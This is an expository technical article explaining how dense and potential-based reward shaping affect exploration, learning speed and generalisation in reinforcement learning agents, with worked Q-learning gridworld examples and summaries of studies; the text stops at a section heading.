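# Dense reward shaping, exploration and generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

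## Background: rewards, exploration and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent receives the reward as a number and adjusts what it does next time, without being told the correct action. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train backgammon and Go programs, robots and, more recently, language models that carry out long computer tasks.

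Designers of reinforcement learning agents have to decide what earns reward and how often. They often give small rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to get there. The worry is that the agent learns one rewarded route, sees little of the rest of its environment and fails when something changes. Whether that happens depends on how the agent learns.

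### How an agent learns

At each step the agent is in some state (in a maze, the cell it occupies), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. The agent knows very little at first. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes a game on 25 squares with prizes, monsters and a repair station, but the agent knows only that there are 250 possible states and four actions. It has no concept of damage, so it has no reason to go to the repair station until it discovers by chance that going there helps.

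The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps late is worth 0.81. This discount can represent a preference for early rewards, or a 10% chance that the game ends at each step.

Many of the gridworld studies use Q-learning or something close to it. The agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each pair of a state and an action: its current estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. After each step it corrects one entry. The rule, as Sutton and Barto (2018) give it in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, is

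Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The max is the highest Q-value available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one, and the step size α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate.

Take a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. The agent starts in cell 1, can move left or right, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching cell 4, where the episode ends. Let α be 0.5 and γ 0.9, and let every Q-value start at zero. At first the agent wanders and nothing changes, because every update computes zero from zeros. Then it happens to step right from cell 3 into the goal, and the Q-value of "right" in cell 3 becomes

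0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

On the next trip, the step right from cell 2 gives no reward, but it leads to a cell with an action worth 0.5. The value of "right" in cell 2 therefore becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The value of "right" in cell 1 first changes on the third trip, when it rises to about 0.10. After many trips, the values for cells 1, 2 and 3 settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Each update changes only the Q-value of the state-action pair the agent has just tried, while all the others "remain frozen" (*Q-Learning*, course notes by Aditya Mahajan). There is a proof that the table converges to the correct values, but it assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, without end. Sutton and Barto call this a minimal requirement for any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in general. An agent that stops visiting part of its environment loses the guarantee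 for that part.

Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, so an update in one state also changes the estimates for others, including states the agent has never seen. These changes can make the estimates more or less accurate.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor above has a sparse reward, which the agent gets only on completing the task. With a dense reward, the agent is rewarded at many steps along the way. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of an environment's possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. The corridor has six transitions, two from each of its first three cells, and one of them is rewarded, so its density is 1/6. Adding 0.1 for every move towards the goal means three are rewarded, which raises the density to 1/2.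 The definition can be used to rank environments, but it sets no threshold at which a reward stops being sparse.

Density is also a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a map in which 3 of 101 transitions gave a reward, a density of about 0.03, and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density, but a randomly moving agent found the exit less often. In a second experiment, they kept density fixed and delayed the reward for completing a subtask by up to four steps. Agents learned worse policies as the delay increased.

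Designers add dense rewards because an agent acting at random in a long task almost never earns a reward. The standard illustration is "deep sea", a test from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent descends a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each row, and finds the reward only if it goes right every time. Random actions succeed with probability 2^−N per episode, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rows and one in a million for 20.

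Language models trained on long tasks have the same problem. In one common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at a task and learns from how each compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. *Tev* (2026) reports that with groups of eight attempts, this happens in 66% of groups when the chance of success is 5%, and in 92% when it is 1%. *T1* (2026) trained a model to work in a computer terminal and found that complete successes were too rare to learn from under a pass/fail reward, so it gave partial credit for each requirement the model satisfied.

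In the corridor, the agent now receives 0.1 for each move towards the goal, so its first step right raises the Q-value of "right" in cell 1 to 0.05, above the zero for "left". After one straight walk to the goal, "right" has the highest Q-value in all three cells. Under the sparse reward, this took three successful trips, and the agent had to complete the first by luck.

The size of the bonus matters, though. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and episodes have no time limit, pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever is worth about 1.72 from the start, while walking to the goal is worth only about 1.62. Sutton and Barto warn that well-meant extra rewards can lead the agent away from the goal in this way. The standard fix is potential-based shaping, which has its own section below. Extra rewards can also point away from the goal from the beginning. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function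 in a Markov decision process* (2025) describes a version of deep sea that slightly rewards each move left and penalises each move right, so a careless learner may collect only evidence against the route to the treasure.

"Reward shaping" here means adding rewards to a task's original reward to speed up learning. Sutton and Barto use "shaping" for a procedure from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which the trainer starts with easily earned rewards and moves in stages towards the real one.

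### Exploration

At each step, an agent with a table of Q-values can exploit, by taking the action with the highest current value, or explore, by trying another action in case the table is wrong. The greedy policy always exploits. Epsilon-greedy exploration follows the greedy policy except on a small fraction of steps, epsilon, when it picks an action at random.

In the long run, epsilon-greedy exploration tries every action in every state the agent keeps returning to. Sutton and Barto point out that such guarantees hold only in the limit and are little guide to how well the method works in practice. If epsilon is 0.1 and there are four actions, the agent takes any particular non-greedy action on 2.5% of its steps. To get three cells away from its usual route when the greedy action in each cell points back, it needs three such steps in a row, which has a chance of about one in 64,000 each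 time it passes the turning. An epsilon-greedy agent therefore explores the edges of its route fairly well but rarely reaches the side rooms.

A more deliberate remedy is to add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for states or actions the agent has rarely tried. The simplest version counts visits and shrinks the bonus as the count grows. The bonus is meant to raise state coverage, the share of the environment's states that the agent visits during training.

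However, an agent's coverage can shrink as its novelty bonus fades. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with a novelty bonus explored a grid of nine rooms widely at first, then collapsed towards the shortest path from start to goal. Another method, which expanded step by step from the states the agent had already mastered, covered more ground. In related nine-room grids, this method did about as well on the main goal and substantially better on randomly placed goals. The two methods differ in more than coverage, so the comparison doesn't prove that coverage caused the better results. It does show that an agent can end up on one narrow route even when it isn't rewarded for each step along that route.

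### What counts as generalising

Older work on reinforcement learning mostly tested agents in the environment they had trained in. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explore-Go* that an agent with a single fixed task needs to act well only in the states along its best route, so learning about other states is wasted effort. Such narrow learning becomes a problem when the test differs from the training.

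In a maze, four things may change:

- The start. The maze and its rewards stay as they were, so correct Q-values are still correct. The question is whether the agent ever learned them in the cells where it now finds itself.
- The goal. The old Q-values lead to the old place. Unless the agent can see the new goal or somebody tells it where the goal is, it can only search.
- The walls. Some moves now fail, or new ones open up, and the Q-values of every action that relied on the old layout are out of date.
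- The appearance. The maze is the same but its colours or textures differ. To a table-based agent that sees the picture, each cell is then a brand-new state. A neural network may or may not carry over what it learned.

These correspond roughly to the four categories in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021): the starting state, the reward, the dynamics and the observations. Of the 55 test environments the survey lists, 42 vary the starting state, only 19 vary the dynamics, and none varies the reward alone. Good results on "generalisation" may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can cope with a moved goal or a blocked passage.

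Weltevrede and colleagues also distinguish changes that the agent could have met in training from changes that it could not. A new starting cell is usually reachable, because the agent could have walked there. A new background colour is unreachable, since no action changes the background. Wide exploration clearly helps with reachable changes, because an agent that had learned the right action in every reachable state would pass the test without generalising in any deep sense.

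The case is less obvious for unreachable changes. Weltevrede and colleagues tested it on a small cross-shaped grid with four training tasks. Each task had its own starting arm and background colour, so colour alone predicted the right move along the best routes. A standard agent trained mainly on those routes and failed when the background took on a new colour. A second agent began each episode with a period of pure exploration, so it learned from many more cells. Colour no longer predicted the right move across this wider set, and the agent coped with the new colour. This is evidence that narrow experience can harm generalisation, but the experiment varied only exploration and not the reward, so it did not test the effect of dense rewards.

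It also matters whether the agent may learn again after the change. In zero-shot testing, as Kirk and colleagues define it, the agent gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. Other studies allow some practice. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trained agents on a small four-room grid, moved them to new layouts and scored them after 20 episodes of adaptation. An agent may fail the first kind of test and pass the second. The practical concern in zero-shot testing is mistakes on arrival, whereas in tests that allow adaptation it is how long the agent takes to recover.

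A common measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, the agent's average return in training minus its average return at test. The gap can be misleading, because an agent that moves at random does equally badly in both and so tends to have a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at test performance and using the gap only as a supplement.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that dense rewards hurt generalisation, which appears explicitly in a study of children exploring mazes, has three steps. First, dense rewards lead the agent to visit fewer states. Second, its Q-values are therefore wrong or unlearned for states away from its route. Third, a change in the environment puts the agent in those states.

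The corridor can show all three if cell 2 has a door to a side passage that leads the long way round to the goal. With the dense reward, a single step right from cell 2 gives "right" a higher Q-value than the untried door, and from then on the agent uses the door only when it takes a random step. If a wall then blocks the corridor between cells 2 and 3, the agent walks to cell 2 and keeps pushing against the wall. This happens even if the agent can still learn, because each failed push multiplies the Q-value of "right" by 0.95, which brings it closer to zero but never below the untried door's value of zero. With or without learning, the agent needs a random step to get through the door.

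The argument that dense rewards harm generalisation by reducing exploration can fail at each step. An agent with a sparse reward also settles on one route once it has found the goal a few times, so any advantage must come from its earlier exploration. Much of that exploration may have taught it nothing, since updates made before the first reward leave every Q-value at zero. A designer can also place dense rewards along several routes, or add an exploration bonus to them. Some changes, such as moving the start a few cells along the old route, never take the agent into unfamiliar territory.

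The cases below test different links in the chain from rewards to exploration to generalisation. Some compare rewards and measure how the agent explores or how fast it learns, and others change the environment without comparing rewards. To test the whole chain, a study would have to train otherwise identical agents on sparse and dense rewards, record which states each one visited, and then test both in the same changed environment.

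## Three gridworlds with the same goal and different trails of small rewards

The cleanest way to see what small rewards do to exploration is to change the rewards and nothing else. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, do this on paper with three versions of one gridworld. Each episode lasts 13 moves and the goal is 13 moves from the start, so the agent gets there only if it makes no detour. Every move works as intended, and reaching the goal pays 1. The best policy is always to walk straight to the goal. The versions differ in what else pays:

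- In the sparse version, nothing else does.
- In the version with a helpful trail, somebody has left breadcrumbs at regular intervals along the shortest path. Each pays 1/26, or about 0.04, the first time the agent reaches it in an episode.
- In the version with a misleading trail, the breadcrumbs lead to a far corner, away from the goal.

Dann and colleagues wanted to explain why epsilon-greedy exploration is widely used and often works, even though in the worst case the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length. Part of their answer is that its performance depends on where the rewards lie. Their results are theorems rather than experiments, but the Q-learning rule from the corridor example is enough to follow what an agent would do.

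### How an agent comes to follow a trail

The helpful trail has a crumb every two steps. The agent has four actions, an epsilon of 0.1 and Q-values that all start at zero. Since the Q-values tie, it moves at random, and it makes the right first two moves in one episode out of 16. When it steps on the crumb, the Q-value of the second move rises from 0 to about 0.019 (with a step size of 0.5 and no discounting). The next time the agent makes the right first move, the value spreads back one cell, and the Q-value of that first move rises to about 0.01.

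These values are tiny, but any value above zero is enough for the greedy policy to now make both moves. An epsilon-greedy agent takes its greedy action on 92.5% of steps, so it walks straight to the first crumb in 86% of episodes, up from 6%. The cells there still have values of zero, so it wanders until it finds the second crumb, and the process repeats. If we ignore detours, the agent learns the whole route in roughly 200 episodes. With the sparse reward, it has to make 13 correct moves in a row by chance, which happens about once in 67 million episodes.

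Meanwhile, the agent's visits become concentrated on the trail. Once all 13 moves are greedy, it makes about one non-greedy move per episode on average, and in 36% of episodes it makes none. From then on, it learns about the rest of the grid almost entirely from single steps off the trail.

The agent with the sparse reward wanders for millions of episodes, so it passes through almost every cell within reach. If it is a Q-learning agent that discards each step after the update, its Q-values are all still zero after this wandering. The algorithm that Dann and colleagues analyse stores every step and refits all its Q-values before each episode, so when it finally finds the goal, it can work out values for all the cells it has crossed. With the helpful trail, this kind of agent learns the task some 300,000 times faster but knows less of the grid. The claim that it knows less is an inference from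 the set-up, since the theorems count episodes and not visited cells.

### Agents that adjust action probabilities directly

Policy-gradient agents, which include most of the large systems in use, don't pick the action with the highest Q-value. They keep a score θ for each action in each state and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Training then nudges the scores. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the size of the nudge:

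change in θ(s, a) ∝ d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and A(s, a) is the advantage, or how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. The first two factors depend on what the agent already does, so the largest updates go to actions it often takes in states it often visits.

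Suppose the agent stands where the misleading trail and the route to the goal split, and takes each of its four actions with probability 25%. The trail action is worth 0.04. The other three are worth practically nothing, including the first step towards the goal, because the agent almost never completes that route. The average value is 0.01, so the advantage is 0.03 for the trail action and −0.01 for each of the others. Training therefore makes the first step of the best route less likely, which gives the agent fewer chances to find out what lies beyond it.

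An epsilon-greedy agent with these settings takes each action at least 2.5% of the time, while softmax probabilities have no such minimum. *Ray Interference* (2019) illustrates why a minimum matters. In a simple choice problem, learning from the agent's own behaviour slows to a halt as performance approaches zero, and mixing in 10% random data prevents this.

Agents can also drift towards a second-best option in problems with a single decision. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. An agent that starts with a 5% chance of taking the best action converges quickly, but one that starts with a 1% chance of taking the best action and a 5% chance of taking another first drifts towards a suboptimal action. Starting with equal probabilities prevents this because the chance of taking the best action then never falls below its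 initial value. That protection depends on the best action giving the highest reward immediately, whereas in the gridworld its reward comes only after twelve more correct moves.

Mei and Osband (2026) report in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that getting out again can take exponentially long. They propose weighting each update by the action's advantage multiplied by how surprising the action was, so that a rare success counts for more. For single-decision problems, they prove that escape time grows only logarithmically with the initial imbalance in a limiting case of the method. This helps an agent learn more from a rare success, but in the misleading gridworld the agent must first reach the goal.

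### The myopic exploration gap

Dann and colleagues call epsilon-greedy and similar methods "myopic", because they add randomness to the currently preferred action and ignore where the agent's knowledge is thin. Their measure, the myopic exploration gap, captures how easily such an agent can discover that its greedy policy is not the best available. For a table-based agent with greedy policy π, it is

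α(π) = max over π′ and c of [ V(π′) − V(π) ] / √c

V is a policy's expected total reward per episode, and π′ is any alternative policy. The number c, which is at least 1, measures how well exploration covers the two policies. It must be large enough that the exploring agent takes each action in each state, at each time step, at least 1/c times as often as either π or π′ would. The gap is therefore the size of an improvement, scaled down according to how rarely the agent finds it by exploring.

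A slightly better policy close to the current one may give a larger gap than a much better one far away, so the alternative doesn't have to be the best policy. Trails of small rewards help because they create better policies close to the current one.

The number of episodes needed grows with 1/α². If the improvement is Δ, the agent must tell apart two noisy averages that differ by Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. If only one episode in c is informative, the agent needs about c/Δ² episodes, which equals 1/α². Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes an agent spends on poor policies grows no faster than this, apart from factors for episode length and problem size. They also construct tasks in which epsilon-greedy exploration can do no better than 1/α².

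With epsilon still at 0.1 and four actions, each particular non-greedy action has a probability of 0.025. In the sparse version, a greedy policy that is wrong at every step can improve only through 13 such moves in a row. The gap is

½ × 0.025^(13/2) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹

On the helpful trail, any imperfect policy misses a crumb or the goal, and it can earn at least 1/26 more by changing at most two moves. The gap is therefore at least

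1/26 × 0.025^(2/2) ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁴

| Gridworld | Gap α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Helpful trail, crumb every 2 steps | at least 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | at most 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Helpful trail, crumb every 4 steps | at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| Misleading trail (every 2 steps), crumbs still missing | at least 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | at most 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Misleading trail, all crumbs collected | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

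Each extra step between small rewards multiplies the value in the last column by 40, so a designer who wants the trail to help has to place the rewards close together.

The table gives worst cases, not forecasts. The figure of 10²¹ applies to an agent whose greedy action is wrong in every cell on its path, whereas a fresh agent that breaks ties at random needs about 67 million episodes. For the helpful trail, the table gives a million episodes, but the rough count above gives about 200. The measure ranks the sparse and helpful versions correctly but exaggerates the difference between them.

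Raising epsilon to 0.5 increases the sparse gap about 35,000-fold, to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the gap on the helpful trail fivefold. But an agent that acts this randomly completes a 13-step route it already knows in only 0.2% of episodes.

### Why the misleading trail is easy to learn and hard to leave

While the agent is still missing crumbs on the misleading trail, it can always improve its policy by changing at most two moves, so it learns this trail as fast as it would learn the helpful one. Once it collects every crumb, small changes only make the policy worse, because the agent loses crumbs if it leaves the trail early and earns nothing for walking part of the way to the goal. With six crumbs, the agent collects a reward of 0.23 per episode, while reaching the goal would give it 1.

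Before training, the agent had a 25% chance of making each correct move towards the goal. If the greedy action now points back to the trail in every cell, that chance is 2.5%. Over 13 moves, the odds of reaching the goal therefore fall from one in 67 million episodes to one in 6.7 × 10²⁰. At a million episodes per second, the agent would need about 21 million years to reach it.

The misleading trail takes time to trap the agent completely. At first the cells away from the trail hold zeros, so an agent that leaves the trail on its first move continues at random, and the odds of reaching the goal are about one in 670 million. But whenever the agent strays and returns to one of the small rewards, the Q-values in the cells it crossed rise and direct it back towards the trail, so further training makes escape less likely. By the myopic exploration gap, the sparse reward and the completed misleading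 trail are equally hard, but for an agent that starts with an empty Q-table, the misleading trail is worse than no trail.

### What the gap leaves out

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) argues that the gap is too pessimistic to be useful. It describes a task in which the agent earns 1 for each correct action, for a total of T, while a separate branch offers T − 1. The task is easy because the agent only has to follow the immediate rewards. But the analysis cannot rule out that the agent settles on the other branch, which it could escape only by changing every action. The resulting guarantee is no better than the one for trying every possible sequence of actions. A distracting reward anywhere in the environment can have this effect. The gap shows that such a branch exists, but doesn't measure how often agents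 settle on it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also collected 155 tasks from standard benchmarks, all small enough to map completely. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by estimating the Q-values of a purely random policy and always taking the action with the highest value. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found the best policy in 80 of these 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51. The misleading gridworld lacks this property because a random agent often finds a crumb but almost never finds the goal. If the benchmarks are representative, traps like this one are a minority but not rare. Benchmark designers probably avoid misleading rewards more carefully than people writing a reward for a new task.

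Two limits matter more for the claim that dense rewards harm generalisation. First, the theory of Dann and colleagues covers only exploration that ignores uncertainty. (It also assigns no benefit to potential-based shaping, which leaves the gap unchanged.) Second, the theory is about how fast an agent learns the task it trains on, where the start, goal and walls never move. An agent that has learned the helpful trail gets a perfect score even if it knows little about the other cells. That ignorance would matter only if, for instance, the agent had to start from one of them.

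### Whether stronger exploration changes the result

In theory, no trail of small rewards can hold an agent for long if it seeks out what it hasn't tried. An algorithm called R-MAX assumes that every untried action gives the highest possible reward and plans accordingly, so it keeps heading for whatever is still unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues show that when moves always work as intended, R-MAX needs at most one episode for each pair of a state and an action. With 50 states and four actions, that is at most 200 episodes, wherever the rewards lie. However, R-MAX depends on a complete table and exact planning, which are out of reach in large environments, so practical methods use rougher substitutes.

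One of these comes from *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025), which trains two policies side by side. One maximises reward as usual, and the other is trained to reach steps with a large temporal-difference error, which is the bracket in the Q-learning rule. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn there. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent picks between them at random, favouring the action with the larger advantage as estimated by the policy that proposed it. The exploring policy maximises the largest single error along a route rather than the sum of errors. Maximising the sum might lead it to avoid the goal, since reaching the goal ends the episode and no more errors can be added.

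Griesbach and D'Eramo added this method to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tested them on eight tasks, including a pendulum, simulated walking robots, a robot arm and a point moving through a maze. Each task had a dense reward, a sparse reward and an "exploration-adverse" reward, which penalised every action and gave a positive reward only at the goal. Under the adverse reward, an agent can always avoid penalties by doing nothing, so it may settle on that instead of looking for the goal.

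The extra exploration made little difference overall with dense rewards, helped somewhat with sparse rewards, and helped a lot with adverse rewards. On the adverse pendulum, no run of plain SAC reached the goal. There were exceptions, such as a hopping robot, where the method brought no improvement even with the difficult rewards. The dense result fits the helpful trail, where simple exploration is enough. But these dense rewards all guided the agent toward the right goal. Even in the one task with a decoy, where a car had an easy goal worth 10 on one side and a harder one worth 100 on the other, the dense reward included the distance to the better goal. Random actions could also occasionally reach every goal, so all the tasks were much easier than the gridworld is after the agent has learned the misleading trail.

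The closest experimental match to the three gridworlds is a study from August 2026. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, and every episode has a new path, so the agent has to find the safe tiles by trial and error and remember them. The four rewards were:

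- sparse, with 1 for reaching the goal;
- aligned, which adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path;
- distractor, which adds about 0.0008 for stepping onto a tile the agent already knows;
- penalty, which subtracts about 0.008 for each step off the path.

Neither the distractor nor the penalty changes the best policy. An agent that revisited tiles forever would collect less than 0.16 in discounted reward, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

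Malegaonkar and colleagues combined each reward with two exploration bonuses. E3B pays for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. NovelD pays for moving into less familiar territory, and only on the first visit in each episode. They also compared six neural networks, five of them with some form of memory. The success rates for one of these, RetNet, after 20 million steps were:

| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
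|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Aligned | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Distractor | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Without a bonus, the aligned reward did better than the sparse one, and the distractor did worse than the sparse one even though it was given as often as the aligned reward. The gridworlds would lead one to expect this order, and all five networks with memory showed it. With either bonus, the distractor did almost no damage.

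The penalty had the most drastic effect. Without a bonus, agents stopped stepping off the path and moved around on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from. With a bonus, the runs with a listed first success reached the goal within 10,000 steps. NovelD's bonus was enough for agents to reach the goal even though it was only about 0.3 times as large per step as the penalty.

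A bonus can do harm when the dense reward is already good. Adding E3B to the aligned reward lowered the success of four of the five networks with memory, while NovelD mostly did no harm. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) also reports that standard curiosity bonuses can hinder learning when rewards are dense. A bonus may also reward the wrong kind of novelty. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment in which an agent maximises a count-based bonus by watching a random display and skipping the one informative observation.

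Exploration also helps only if the agent can use what it finds. Two older memory networks, GRU and LSTM, never got above 0.31 on the invisible path with any combination of reward and bonus. On a second task, where the agent must remember an object and pick the matching one at the end of a corridor, the distractor and the penalty did much less damage. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the penalty's mild effect there to the lack of a penalty-free state where the agent could settle, but their appendix describes an action in that task that carries no penalty, so the explanation is incomplete.

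## Gridworlds with potential-based rewards

On the misleading trail, walking straight to the goal was still the best policy, but the agent failed to find it. Small rewards can also change which policy is best, as in the four-cell corridor, where pacing gave more reward than reaching the goal. In a well-known example from 1998, which Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides on reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

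Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal. This theorem is the usual reason for calling a dense reward safe, but it guarantees less about exploration and generalisation than "safe" suggests.

### The reward loop

In a corridor of five cells, an agent starts in cell 1 and receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, with no discounting (γ = 1). If the designer adds 0.1 for every step forward, walking straight to the goal earns 1.4. But stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns 0.1 every two steps, so the agent has 1.5 after 29 steps. Without a time limit, it can always collect more by putting off the goal.

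Potential-based shaping gives each cell a score, called its potential and written Φ, and rewards the agent with the change in potential at each step. If the potentials of the five cells are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, a step forward still earns 0.1, but a step back now earns −0.1. The shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero because the agent returns to the potential it started from. Every route from cell 1 to the goal therefore earns 0.4 in shaping, however long it takes.

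With discounting, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared the two kinds of bonus on two 9×9 grids, one crossed by a wall with one gap and the other by a line of lava with one gap. The agents used PPO and saw only a small patch of the grid. Some received a bonus whenever their straight-line distance to the goal fell, with no penalty when it rose. None of these 20 runs learned its task, and their greedy policies looped in almost every episode. With a potential-based bonus using the same distance, agents finished training with average success rates of 97% on the walled grid and 61% on the lava grid.

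### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and last terms. If the last state is terminal and has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. In a task that never ends, the last term tends to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

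Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start, so it cannot change how the policies rank. The same holds from any state, so the correct Q-values under shaping are the original ones minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, a designer cannot rely on any other form of added reward, because in some environments it can make a worse policy optimal.

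Terminal states must have zero potential, or the agent might prefer one ending to another because of its potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also set the potential to zero when an episode runs out of time, which causes a problem in one of their experiments, described below.

The theorem holds for any potential, including a badly wrong one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take potentials from a vision language model. But the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, not that the agent finds one quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from useful parts of the environment.

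In the lava grid, the potentials were negative, so an agent that stepped into lava moved from a negative potential to zero and collected a bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, but only reaching the goal earns the task reward, so stepping into lava is never the best choice. However, an agent that has not yet found the goal has never received the task reward. Over the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the straight-line potential and the larger of two fields of view died in 53% of episodes, compared with about 23% for agents with the sparse reward.

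### Shaping as a change in starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a table-based agent can replace the shaping rewards by adding Φ(s) to each initial Q-value and learning from the original reward.

Take the step from cell 2 to cell 3 in the corridor, with a step size of 0.5. An agent that receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros updates the Q-value of "right" to

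0 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0 − 0) = 0.05

An agent without shaping rewards starts with −0.3 for every action in cell 2 and −0.2 for every action in cell 3. Its update is

−0.3 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2 + 0.3) = −0.25

Both values rise by 0.05 because the difference between the two cells' starting values replaces the missing bonus. Wiewiora proves by induction that if two such agents have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

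The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. In both tables, the Q-value of "right" in cell 2 is therefore 0.05 higher than those of the untried actions. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax policies depend only on the differences between actions' Q-values within a state, so the two agents behave identically. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks. It also does not automatically carry over to policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values.

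This also means that a potential gives the agent no preference between actions in a cell where it has not yet tried any. The agent has to move before it can learn whether the potential rises.

### Why epsilon-greedy exploration gets no direct help

Dann and colleagues conclude that potential-based shaping does not make epsilon-greedy exploration itself more efficient, because it leaves their exploration gap unchanged. Shaping does not change the differences in return between policies, and for a given greedy policy, random steps still lead to the same states.

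Yet shaping often speeds up learning in practice. To explain this, Dann and colleagues use a tree in which the agent makes a series of left-or-right choices and only one path leads to a reward of 1. With 20 choices, a random agent succeeds about once in a million episodes. The shaped version gives a reward of 1 for a correct first choice and subtracts 1 at the first mistake after that. The total reward is still 1 for the correct path and 0 for every other path.

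Suppose all Q-values start at 0. The agent soon tries the correct first choice, receives 1 and repeats it. When it later takes a wrong turn, the value of that action falls below 0, which is still the value of the alternative, so the greedy policy switches to the correct turn. The agent has only 19 such mistakes to rule out, and the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the number of choices.

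If all Q-values start at −1, the value of a wrong turn stays at −1, because a wrong turn costs 1. A correct turn also appears to be worth −1, because it leads to a state whose Q-values are still −1. After the first choice, the agent has no reason to prefer either direction and has to complete the path by luck, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average.

The rewards and the exploration rule are the same in both cases. The agent learns quickly when its starting values are optimistic, that is, at least as high as the correct ones. The value of an action that turns out badly then falls below the values of untried actions, so the greedy policy tries one of those instead. With pessimistic starting values, almost anything the agent tries can look at least as good as the alternatives, so it may never try them. Under the original reward, starting values of zero are pessimistic along the path to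 the goal, which is why the agent without shaping also needs an exponential number of episodes.

Dann and colleagues deliberately leave starting values out of their theory, so their conclusion doesn't rule out large gains from shaping, but implies that those gains have a different source.

### Adding a constant to the potential

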